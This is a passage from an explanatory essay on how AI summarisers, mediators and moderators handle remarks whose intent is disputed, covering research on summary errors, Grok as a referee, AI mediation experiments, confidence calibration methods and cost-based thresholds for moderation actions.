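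GPT-3.5's wording is safer for a disputed remark, but Hua and colleagues count explicit descriptions of tone as a strength. They found such descriptions in all 20 human summaries they examined closely, compared with 75% of the model's, and suggest that models should improve on this. A developer who followed that advice without making an exception for disputed remarks would get a summariser that takes sides more often. The prompt in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) gives "sarcastic or sincere" as an example of the tone a model should track, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about.

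Summaries can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. Hua and colleagues asked 20 students to predict whether arguments would turn abusive, using either the transcript or a summary:

| What the students read | Correct predictions | Confidence (1 to 5) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60% | 3.5 | 132 seconds |
| GPT-3.5's summary | 59% | 3.6 | 45 seconds |
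| Human-written summary | 62% | 4.0 | 31 seconds |

The students would have been right half the time by guessing. They were predicting what would happen next, not judging what anyone had meant, but a manager who reads only a summary of Ana's call could become overconfident in the same way.

### Errors in meeting records

Organisations increasingly treat AI answers about meetings as authoritative records, according to Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*. They tested three OpenAI models on transcripts of 20 product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. One AI system asked the sort of questions a participant might ask, and another compared the answers with the transcript. They found 1,049 faulty answers, including these types (the examples are invented):

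| Type of error | Share of faulty answers | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Confident paraphrase of ambiguous wording | 27.3% | "Ana told Ben off." |
| Wrong speaker | 16.0% | "Ben wrote 'Nice of you to join us' to Ana." |
| Tentative discussion presented as a decision | 13.4% | "The team agreed that Ben must be on time." |
| Wrong account of someone's intent or reasons | 4.0% | "Ana was annoyed because Ben had missed her update." |

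Many disputes about intent begin with ambiguous wording and would fall under the first row, so errors about intent may be more common than the last row suggests.

Better models made fewer errors of both main kinds, but improved less at handling ambiguity than at naming the right speaker. Based on the published figures, GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased ambiguous wording too confidently in about 4.3% of its answers, and GPT-5.2-chat in about 1.5%. The rate of naming the wrong speaker fell proportionally more, from about 3.0% to 0.6%. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the system that asked the questions learned to focus on the kinds that caused errors. In a comparison on five transcripts, randomly targeted questions led to errors less than half as often.

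Nobody asked the speakers in these meetings what they had meant. That matters less here than it would for a moderator's verdict, because a checker can object to "Ana told Ben off" just by noticing that Ana's words don't establish what she intended.

Errors about who spoke are easier to correct than errors about meaning. The system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a one-sentence summary for each speaker, so that people in the meeting can point out words it has assigned to the wrong person. Ana and Ben could also correct a description of their exchange, but their corrections might differ. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for marking errors in dialogue summaries, includes both swapped speakers and "changed meaning". An annotator can find a swapped speaker by checking the transcript, but can't always tell whether "mocked" changes Ana's meaning.

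### Disagreement that drops out

A summary can also hide a dispute by reporting only the more common view. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The models tended to under-represent minority views. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), so the size of the problem is uncertain.

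The people in that study stated their opinions outright. A disagreement about a remark is easier to miss, because most of those present may never mention it. If nine of ten colleagues took the remark as a greeting, a summary of the majority's impression would leave out Ben's objection, which is the reason anyone needs a record.

Sometimes a model's instructions allow it to report a consensus when people disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a model to summarise the "consensus" of a four-person chat, defined as any position that at least two participants share. If two people heard a greeting and two heard a reproach, both readings would qualify. The study had a reason for this definition, since a second AI agent then encouraged the group to question the consensus, but nothing in an ordinary meeting record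 would prompt readers to do so.

### Asking Grok to explain a post

On the social network X, people can ask for an interpretation in the middle of an argument by tagging Grok, xAI's AI assistant, which replies publicly in the thread. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these requests from March to May 2025. Four in five were replies in existing threads.

About 4.4% of the requests, or 7,400, asked Grok to explain, summarise or translate specific content, as in "Explain this post". Another 12.5%, or 21,000, were debate prompts such as "Who is right?". These figures show that people ask Grok to interpret posts and take sides, but they don't measure how often people ask what a writer meant, because the first category includes translations and the second includes questions such as whether Messi is better than Ronaldo. A model assigned the categories, and two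 research assistants who checked a sample found it only moderately accurate.

Other research on Grok also describes it as a referee. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) identified ten roles in 41,735 interactions, including "truth arbiter", "advocate" and "adversary". *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined 182,707 threads and found that users often call on Grok as an authority in polarised political debates.

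Bobek and colleagues did not assess whether Grok's answers were right. They cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time, but that research concerns facts, not what a writer meant. Grok typically replied in under three minutes, and its median reply got 44 views. Even a reply with so few views can matter if the two people arguing see it.

Bringing in an AI system may make an exchange less hostile. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections of false claims, half made through Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections people made directly and none of those made through Grok. However, people who choose to involve Grok may differ from those who don't. A factual correction is also less personal than a verdict on someone's motives, so Ana might well react angrily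 if Grok said she had meant to humiliate Ben.

### Experiments with AI mediators

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediation with 164 people who played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who believed the wrong jersey had arrived. The seller maintained that the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a negative review of the other, and they could bargain over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

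The sellers had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were untrained and recruited online. The AI mediator used one version of GPT-5 to decide when to step in and another to write the messages. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

| Mediator | Disputes | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 53% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 46% |
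| Human | 50 | 21 | 42% |

The differences in agreement rates could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the AI mediator's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points worse than a human mediator's to 30 points better.

The evidence on joint gains, the combined value of a deal to both sides, is also weak. The AI mediator seemed to do better than human mediators when the two sides cared about different things and so had more to trade, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). It did suggest trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators.

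The clearest result was that sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI mediator's messages, while human mediators produced no significant drop. However, GPT-4.1 rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly matched for sadness and fear.

Hale and Gratch told the AI mediators to step in if the parties misunderstood each other, but they didn't report whether the mediators correctly described what the parties meant. The experiment therefore shows that an AI mediator can calm people and propose deals, but it doesn't show that the mediator understands them.

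*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that prepares human disputants for mediation. In two studies, with 38 and 22 participants, the system discussed a conflict between roommates with one party and wrote a report for the later mediation. Immediately after the discussion, participants rated how prepared they felt, but the researchers did not test the joint session. An error in such a report could be serious, because the mediator may form a view of a party from it before meeting them. A system that hears one party at a time may also accept that party's story too readily.

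*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that a mediator might perform in a "flame war", a long exchange of online insults. In "judgment", a model assesses the thread, including which claims are unfair and where the quarrel escalated. In "steering", it writes a message to calm the participants and bring them back to what they disagree about. The steering message may draw on the judgment but doesn't have to.

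Researchers tested 12 models on 737 real Reddit threads, using a small language model to simulate how the participants would react to the mediation. In these simulations, toxic wording and exclamation marks became less common, but argumentativeness hardly changed. Another model scored the 12 models' judgments and messages against principles that people had checked, and their average scores ranged from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10. Nobody asked the original posters what they had meant, so a judgment could score well and still misstate their intentions.

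Models that scored well on judgment also tended to score well on steering. Some models may be better at both, so this doesn't show that a mediator has to judge a dispute before it can calm people down. A direct test would compare how human disputants respond to steering messages written with and without a judgment.

Cultural differences make it harder to infer a speaker's attitude. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 1,661 dialogues in which two simulated people from different countries clash over values. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The mediator has to infer how a speaker sees cultural differences, for example as a threat or as unimportant, and choose a response that moves the speaker towards accepting those differences.

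Before extra training, models chose the right moment to step in only 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The researchers defined the right moment as the turn where they had told a simulated speaker to start the conflict, but a good mediator might reasonably wait longer. The tested models were also small or old. Training on similar dialogues raised the accuracy of three of them above 91%, but they may have learned to spot how these scripts introduce a conflict.

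Here Lee and colleagues did know the attitude behind the remark that started the conflict, because they had assigned it. Human reviewers also checked a model's labels for the speakers' attitudes. But the researchers scored mediators on their timing and on whether the speaker's attitude later improved, not on whether the mediators had described that attitude correctly. With real people, a mediator that mistakes a plain disagreement for cultural insensitivity could insult someone.

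### Finding out what was meant, or settling without deciding it

The jersey dispute could end without anyone establishing whether the buyer misread the listing. If the buyer returns the jersey for a refund and both sides delete their reviews, each can still believe the other was at fault. Ana and Ben could also settle without deciding whether her words were a greeting or a reproach, because some promises make sense either way. For example, Ana might agree not to comment on late arrivals where everyone can see it, and Ben might agree to send a message when he is running late.

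Human mediation somewhat supports this approach. Hale and Gratch describe a common view that mediators should stay neutral and help people reach their own voluntary agreement. A facilitative mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, while an evaluative mediator also suggests solutions. Hale and Gratch think their AI mediator may be closer to an evaluative one. But even an evaluative mediator can propose a deal without ruling on what someone meant.

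A ruling would also be risky. If an AI mediator ruled that a speaker meant a remark as a reproach whenever it was 70% confident, it would be wrong about roughly three in ten of the speakers it accused, even if its confidence was calibrated. Those speakers would have little reason to regard it as neutral afterwards.

The main argument for finding out what someone meant is that some quarrels rest on a misunderstanding. If Ana shows Ben that she greets everyone this way and he believes her, they have nothing left to settle. If she did mean a reproach, the real problem may be whatever prompted it. For example, if Ben's lateness had forced her to start his presentation for him, an agreement about chat messages would leave her as annoyed as before.

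People can also accept a settlement without being content with it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes, with models playing everyone involved. They therefore measured satisfaction separately from acceptance, and they report signs of "surface-level consensus". No people took part, so this is only weak evidence about how people behave. The simulation also gave its mediators the facts of each case, but nobody can give a mediator the fact of what Ana meant.

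How much people care about an admission probably depends on their relationship. When sellers in the jersey experiment divided 100 points among the issues, they assigned an average of 15 to an apology and 39 to avoiding a refund. These sellers were strangers playing a role for money, and colleagues who have to work together may care much more. An apology is also hard to word if people disagree about what it is for. In one of the mediated disputes, the buyer refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake.

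Human mediators have goals besides calming people down. In a survey that Hale and Gratch cite, most professional mediators said they encourage people to express their emotions freely, and other researchers argue that emotions reveal which values a conflict threatens. An AI mediator that moves quickly to discussing trade-offs may lower Ben's anger before anyone learns why the message hurt him.

A mediator can look into what someone meant without ruling on it. It can ask Ana in private, where she has less to lose by admitting to a reproach, and use her answer to suggest a better agreement without repeating it to Ben. This depends on confidentiality. If their employer can read Ana's conversation with the AI system, she has nearly as much reason to deny a reproach as she would in public.

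Leaving the question open is least suitable when one person has power over the other or has made similar remarks before. If Peet's executive and intern only agreed to communicate better, the executive would avoid blame again, and the intern would have accepted some responsibility for the executive's behaviour. When a penalty or someone's protection depends on what the speaker meant, the case should go to a person with the authority to gather evidence and decide.

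## How can a model be trained to report several readings?

A summariser or mediator that leaves a dispute open needs a model that can give each reading a sensible probability. Developers can adjust the probabilities of a finished model, retrain it on the votes of many readers, or reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Adjusting the probabilities takes the fewest resources and brings much of the benefit. But all these methods teach a model to match labels. If the labels are strangers' votes, the model learns how strangers would read Ana's message, which may differ from what she meant.

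### Adjusting a finished model

A model that classifies remarks gives every reading a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by the same number, *T*. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the score for reading *k*, its probability becomes

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "reproach" scores two points more than "greeting" for Ana's message. The model gives "reproach" a probability of 98% if *T* is 0.5, 88% if *T* is 1 and 73% if *T* is 2. Developers pick the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. Adjusting *T* changes the model's confidence but not which reading it ranks first.

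Fitting *T* to majority labels can make a model worse at predicting individual annotators' labels, and the artificial example from Tao and colleagues shows why. Annotators always agreed about two of the three clusters in the data, but in the middle cluster 70% would choose one label and 30% another. The majority vote gave every item in that cluster the 70% label, so the model scored best by treating that label as almost certain. The fitted *T* was 0.62, which made the model more confident when it should have become less confident.

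Many real models start out so overconfident that even majority labels improve them. Tao and colleagues tested two language models on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had judged each pair of sentences, and measured calibration error against individual annotators' labels:

| How they adjusted the confidence | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| *T* fitted to majority labels | 10.6% | 11.6% |
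| *T* fitted to all the votes | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| *T* fitted to one vote per pair | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| *T* fitted to softened majority labels | 4.2% | 2.7% |

To fit *T* to all the votes, they minimised the soft-label loss,

$$L(T)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k \pi_k(x_i)\,\log p_k(x_i)$$

where π<sub>k</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the share of annotators who chose reading *k* for item *x<sub>i</sub>*. If readers split 60–40 over a remark, its part of the loss is smallest when the model also says 60–40. A majority label replaces those shares with 100 and 0, so the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty.

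Training on a single vote per item works nearly as well as training on every vote. One vote misrepresents any one remark by turning a 60–40 split into 100–0 or 0–100, but the errors average out over many remarks, and the developers have only one number to estimate. In all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tested, one vote per item came within 0.6 percentage points of using every vote. A company could therefore ask each employee about a few different messages instead of asking everyone about the same ones. It would have to assign the messages at random, because if one person labelled everything, the model would learn that person's readings.

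When a dataset keeps only the majority labels, Tao and colleagues soften them using the model's average uncertainty. If the model gives the majority label a probability of 80% on average, they spread the other 20% evenly over all possible labels. This reduced the error by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary majority labels. It works well only if the model's average uncertainty resembles the disagreement among readers, which nobody can check without the readers' individual votes.

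A more flexible adjustment doesn't make up for fitting to the wrong labels. An adjustment with many more parameters, fitted to majority labels, did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations. ChaosNLI is the most relevant of the four datasets to disputed remarks, because the other three contained images and two of those used simulated annotators.

### Retraining on readers' votes

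Soft-label training uses the same loss, but it changes the whole model instead of one number. If three annotators rate a comment "moderately severe" and two rate it "severe", the training target is 60% "moderately severe" and 40% "severe". In principle, the model can then learn which features of a remark tend to divide people.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds to adjustment. Its main dataset has 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people rated each comment's severity, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained a model on majority labels, improved it in steps, and measured the squared error between its probabilities and the share of annotators who chose each rating. Because five votes are a small sample, even a model that exactly predicted the split in the wider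 population of annotators would have an error of about 0.069. The last column shows how far each step closed the gap between the original model's error and 0.069.

| Model | Squared error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With *T* fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a 12-number adjustment fitted to the annotators' shares | 0.144 | 67% |
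| Retrained on the shares, with the same 12-number adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

Adjustment alone achieved about 96% of the improvement from retraining and adjustment combined. Retraining alone gave an error of 0.155, slightly worse than adjusting the original model. The 12-number adjustment worked equally well with one vote per comment.

The pattern partly held on two other datasets. For irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, and retraining raised this to 67%. For abuse directed at chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%. The 12-number adjustment did not improve on temperature scaling on either dataset. Developers therefore need to test which adjustment suits their own data.

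Checking accuracy against majority labels would have hidden most of these differences. Before any adjustment, the version trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 0.685, similar to the 0.696 of the version trained on shares, but the first version's squared error was nearly twice as large. (An F1 score combines the fraction of cases a model finds with the fraction of its labels that are right.)

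Better probabilities did not help the models identify the comments that people disagreed about. Given a contested comment and a clear one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one only 54% of the time, and this stayed close to chance after adjustment. Much of the improvement evidently came from making the model less confident in general. Ben could learn from such a model that Ana's colleagues often disagree about messages of this kind, but not whether they would disagree about this one.

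Models trained on soft labels can also be too cautious. They rarely came close to certainty, even when all five annotators had agreed. The models' errors were largest on these unanimous comments, at 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split the annotators three to two. A moderator using such a model might see a blatant threat described as open to interpretation.

### Groups and individual readers

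The irony dataset records whether each annotator was a man or a woman, so Bisharat and colleagues could check whose judgments the models matched. Men and women called about the same share of texts ironic, 32% and 30%, but the majority judgment among men differed from the majority judgment among women on 26% of the texts.

| Model | Error for men's votes | Error for women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
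| The same model after adjustment | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the annotators' shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups benefited, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.04. A model that gives one distribution per text can't match both groups when they read the text differently. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because a group with fewer or more varied votes per text is harder for any model to match.

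Models of individual annotators avoid this limitation by predicting how each person would label a remark. A developer can then combine the predictions for the readers who matter. In a version called jury learning, the developer chooses whose judgments the system should follow. For Ana's message, the jury might be the colleagues who were on the call.

The training data for these models must include several labels from each person and identify who gave each one, but many datasets record only the totals. Bisharat and colleagues didn't test this approach, but the best teams in the 2025 LeWiDi competition did well by predicting individuals' labels first, although only for people already in the training data. Someone also has to choose the jury. A jury of Ana's friends and a jury of people who are often late might give very different shares, and better training can't settle which jury an employer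 should use.

### Teaching a language model to state the split

Developers can directly train a language model to state how confident it is in its answer. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for sarcasm, offensiveness and positive or negative sentiment in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. Their models give a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

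In the first stage of training, the model imitates examples with explanations that GPT-4o wrote after seeing how annotators voted. This stage gives more weight to getting the label right when annotators agreed, and to explaining the disagreement when they didn't. In the second stage, the model writes several answers to each example, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers score higher if they explain well and state a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose that label.

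In one example from the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the person replies "HELLOOOOO STEVE!" Three in five annotators found the reply sarcastic. Before training, Qwen3 labeled it sarcastic with 88% confidence. After training, it gave the same label with 64% confidence, and its output mentioned that some people might hear playful excitement.

The table shows the average gap between the stated and actual shares across the sarcasm test set:

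| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 points | 39.4 points |
| Imitating majority labels | 21.6 points | 31.3 points |
| Imitating labels, explanations and confidence | 15.8 points | 13.4 points |
| Full two-stage method | 14.6 points | 12.6 points |

Training the models only to imitate majority labels accounted for about three quarters of Qwen3's improvement, but less than a third of Llama's. Adding explanations and confidence to the examples accounted for most of the rest. The more elaborate parts of the method narrowed the gap by only about one more point. Putting two worked examples in the prompt instead of training made the gap slightly larger for both models.

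The skill transferred poorly between tasks. After Qwen3 was trained on offensiveness, its average error on sarcasm fell from 42.3 to 26.5 points, but the correlation between its stated shares and the actual ones rose only from 0.34 to 0.35. Its estimates had apparently become less extreme without the model getting much better at predicting which replies more people would find sarcastic.

The scoring in the second stage is also flawed. It uses absolute distance from the votes of about five annotators, so a model can score better by exaggerating large majorities, as in the LeWiDi competition. Using squared distance would fix this.

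### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a language model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *c* is 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 when it doesn't, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

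$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of matching the label. The penalty is a squared error, a proper scoring rule, and the expected reward works out as

$$E[R]=p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]$$
$$=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which makes the last term zero. It then earns *p*² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to match. If "reproach" has a 60% chance of matching, answering "reproach" with 60% confidence earns 0.36. The same answer with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and "greeting" with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

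Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Some other penalties also fail. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, less than the zero a model would get for giving an answer certain to be wrong with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions whose supporting evidence was sometimes missing. With their reward, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the error was still large at 0.21, though less than half the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Such a system could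 tell Ben that Ana probably meant a reproach, then tell him she probably didn't when he asked again.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and adds a use for the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

### Whose label earns the reward?

These experiments used questions with known answers. For a disputed remark, the developers have to decide whose label counts as right, and the same formula can then train opposite answers. Take the earlier example of 100 posts in which 60% of readers hear an insult but only 40 of the writers meant one, and suppose the model can't tell the posts apart. The formula gives these results:

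| Label in the reward | Best answer | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen reader's | Insult | 60% |
| The majority's | Insult | 100% |
| The author's | Not an insult | 60% |

If the labels come from readers, *p* is the share of readers who hear an insult, and if they come from authors, it is the chance that the author reports having meant one. The stated confidence therefore reflects whichever of the three standards the developers built into the reward, regardless of which one the prompt specifies.

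A developer could train one model on both kinds of label by asking it separately how people would take a remark and what its author meant. For the question about readers, the training should draw a new reader each time it uses a remark, because a model that repeatedly sees one person's vote may memorise it and become certain. Author labels carry the same risk because each remark has only one author, so the training needs remarks from many authors. The model would also learn any lies in the labels.

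### Several answers at once

A model that gives one answer and a confidence leaves out the alternatives. If it labels Ana's message "60% reproach", a reader can't tell whether the other 40% is a greeting, a tease or both. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. When only one answer can be right, a further rule keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 100%.

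If Ana's message had only two possible readings and the model listed both, one would always match the label. The first part of the reward would be constant, so only the accuracy of the confidences would matter. With labels from readers, the best output would be "reproach 60%, greeting 40%". If there are more readings than places on the list, listing the most likely ones gives the highest reward, so the model could leave out an unusual reading that happens to be Ben's.

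Puri and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, where a patient's symptoms often fit several conditions. One sample output gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. They compared a model trained to list three diagnoses with a model trained to give one and asked three times. The list contained more correct diagnoses on average, 0.77 compared with 0.65, and took less than half as much text. But its top diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On questions with missing evidence, the list's top answer was no less accurate than the single-answer model's.

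A mediator may accept a somewhat worse first guess in exchange for a better list of readings, because the people in the dispute can help choose between them. A moderator that has to act on the top reading might prefer the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues didn't test either model on what people mean by their remarks.

### Learning hostility from one expert

Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, take almost the opposite approach, training a model to recover a single correct reading. They study mock politeness, polite remarks that carry an attack, in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort tells a newly pregnant rival that she is "truly blessed" to have conceived within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child isn't his. The Empress understands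 the hint, but a less astute consort takes the compliment as sincere.

The correct answers come from one analyst's 47 hours of video commentary on the drama. A language model turned the commentary into labels for what the speaker intended, whether the wording matched the feeling behind it, and how each listener took the remark. An English podcast or the original novel supported the answers to about two thirds of the resulting test questions.

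Kang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 338 worked examples, which raised its score on multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 52.3%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the expert's labels. They also gave it extra practice on questions it had answered wrongly but could get right more often than chance over repeated attempts. Its final score was 67.0%. Training on examples with shuffled content hardly helped, so the model had learned more than the format of the answers.

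The reward doesn't penalize misplaced confidence or give credit for a second plausible reading. This is easier to defend for a drama than for an office dispute. A drama's writers decided what the characters intended, and later episodes often reveal it, so a careful analyst may well recover the intended meaning. A single expert reading Ana's message, like any other reader, wouldn't know what she was thinking.

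The dataset does preserve differences between listeners, which are closer to what Ana and Ben disagree about. Training raised the model's score from 34.2% to 67.5% on multiple-choice questions about what a particular listener privately concluded. But its score barely changed, from 26.9% to 27.4%, when it had to describe every listener's reaction in its own words. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, scored only 58.4% on that task. Choosing the right reading from a list seems much easier to teach than producing the readings.

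### Will it see hostility in sincere remarks?

Kang and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that training a model on hidden insults might make it suspicious of ordinary politeness. Their trained models had to label each line "aligned" if the words matched the feeling, "partial mismatch" if they partly did, and "inverted" if they concealed the opposite feeling. The models chose "inverted" too often. The version trained only on worked examples gave that label to 42 of the 71 partial mismatches.

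Those lines did conceal something, so the errors show that the model exaggerated a mismatch but not that it invented one. The error rate on the 53 aligned lines, before and after training, would matter more for Ana.

A test on English tweets bears more directly on sincere remarks. The tweets came from iSarcasmEval, a successor to iSarcasm that is also labelled by the people who wrote the tweets. The trained model's F1 score for sarcasm was 31.4 out of 100, so either most of the tweets it flagged as sarcastic were sincere, or it missed more than three quarters of the sarcastic ones. The original model scored 28.1, so it had much the same problem, and the training seems to have helped slightly. Sarcasm also differs from hostility, since people are often sarcastic about things like the weather.

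The mix of remarks in the training data may matter more than the method. About 43% of the lines in Kang and colleagues' mismatch test were inverted, which is plausible for rival consorts but not for most offices. Suppose a model has learned to expect that proportion, and a line's wording justifies 80% confidence that it is inverted. In an office where only one polite remark in ten is covertly hostile, the same wording would justify about 37%. A model that still reported 80% would misread many people who were only being polite as hostile.

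Developers could reduce this risk by training the model on many sincere uses of the same polite phrases and calibrating its confidence on messages from the place where people will use it. They should also report how often the model finds hostility in remarks that weren't meant to be hostile. Simply telling a model about mock politeness may not help. Adding a textbook definition to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points in the three models Kang and colleagues tested, perhaps because it led them to look for attacks.

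### The labels that are missing

None of these methods supplies writers' own labels of what they meant in real disputes. The annotators of the Instagram comments were outsiders, and the consorts are fictional. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus records how sarcastic the writers meant to be, but they were responding to imaginary situations, and Lu and colleagues trained on observers' votes instead. In iSarcasm, people described their own real tweets, but they weren't explaining themselves to an angry colleague.

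Such labels are hard to collect because people would have to give them before anyone knows which messages will cause a dispute. Once Ben has complained, Ana has a reason to call her message a greeting. Researchers could ask volunteers to record privately what they meant soon after sending a message, then wait to see which messages cause a dispute. If one message in 500 did, the researchers would need 100,000 labelled messages to get 200 disputes. People who expect to send hostile messages might also decline to take part.

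Even 200 disputes could be useful, because a simple adjustment needs far fewer labels than retraining. In one of Tao and colleagues' image datasets, about 250 examples were enough to fit a good temperature. Researchers could use a similar number of author labels to estimate how often remarks that 60% of readers take as reproaches were meant that way. They would have to keep the labels confidential and hide from the model which party was asking, as self-blinding does. With 200 disputes, the estimated overall share of speakers who meant a reproach would still have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the margin would be much wider for any one workplace or kind of remark.

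## What should the system say and do when the meaning stays uncertain?

Even a well-trained system will often be about 60% confident that a remark was hostile, with no more evidence to look at. What it should do then depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be. That has nothing to do with what the speaker meant, so the estimate should stay at 60% whatever the system decides to do. It's easy to let the choice of action change the estimate. A moderator who has decided to remove a post may start describing it as an attack, and an adviser who wants to calm Ben down may tell him that Ana was surely joking.

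### How confident is confident enough?

Let *p* be the probability that the author had hostile intent. Acting against an innocent author costs *A*, and failing to act against a hostile one costs *O*. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pO*. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)A<pO$$

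which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{A}{A+O}$$

If acting on a wrong reading is as bad as failing to act on a right one, the system should act when it is more than 50% confident in its reading. If acting on a wrong reading is three times as bad, it should act only when it is more than 75% confident.

This example applies the rule to a post that a moderator considers 60% likely to be hostile. The harm figures are invented, and a mistaken warning counts as 1. Wrongly withholding an action allows the harm it would have prevented, so that figure is higher for stronger actions.

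| Action | Cost if wrong | Cost of wrongly omitting it | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 60% | Expected cost of not acting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Removal | 4 | 6 | 40% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Permanent ban | 60 | 10 | 86% | 24 | 6 |

At 60% confidence, a warning or a removal is better than doing nothing, but a ban is much worse than doing nothing, so the same estimate can justify some penalties and not others.

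The thresholds only compare each action with doing nothing, so a moderator with several options also has to compare those options with one another. At 60%, a warning saves 1.4 units on average and a removal saves 2.0, so removal is the best choice. Below 50%, a warning saves more than removal, although removal is still better than doing nothing down to 40%. A ban is best only above about 93%.

Someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and a model can't learn that from labels of what people meant. A mistaken ban mostly harms the author, while a missed insult mostly harms the target, so the two are unlikely to agree on how to weigh these mistakes. Publishing the thresholds would at least let them see what they disagree about.

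The rule also needs the right probability. In the earlier example of 100 posts, 60% of readers heard an insult in each post, but only 40 of the writers meant one. A moderator enforcing a ban on intended insults would remove all 100 posts if they used the readers' 60%. At the correct figure of 40%, removal gains nothing on average and a warning is the better choice.

When a missed threat could be catastrophic, the threshold can be very low, so security staff could reasonably search the bag of the woman who joked about TNT. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies similar reasoning to users' requests. It says Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one in 1,000 users, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. By the rule above, refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense if wrongly helping is at least 999 times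 as bad as wrongly refusing.

### What the system can do besides ruling on intent

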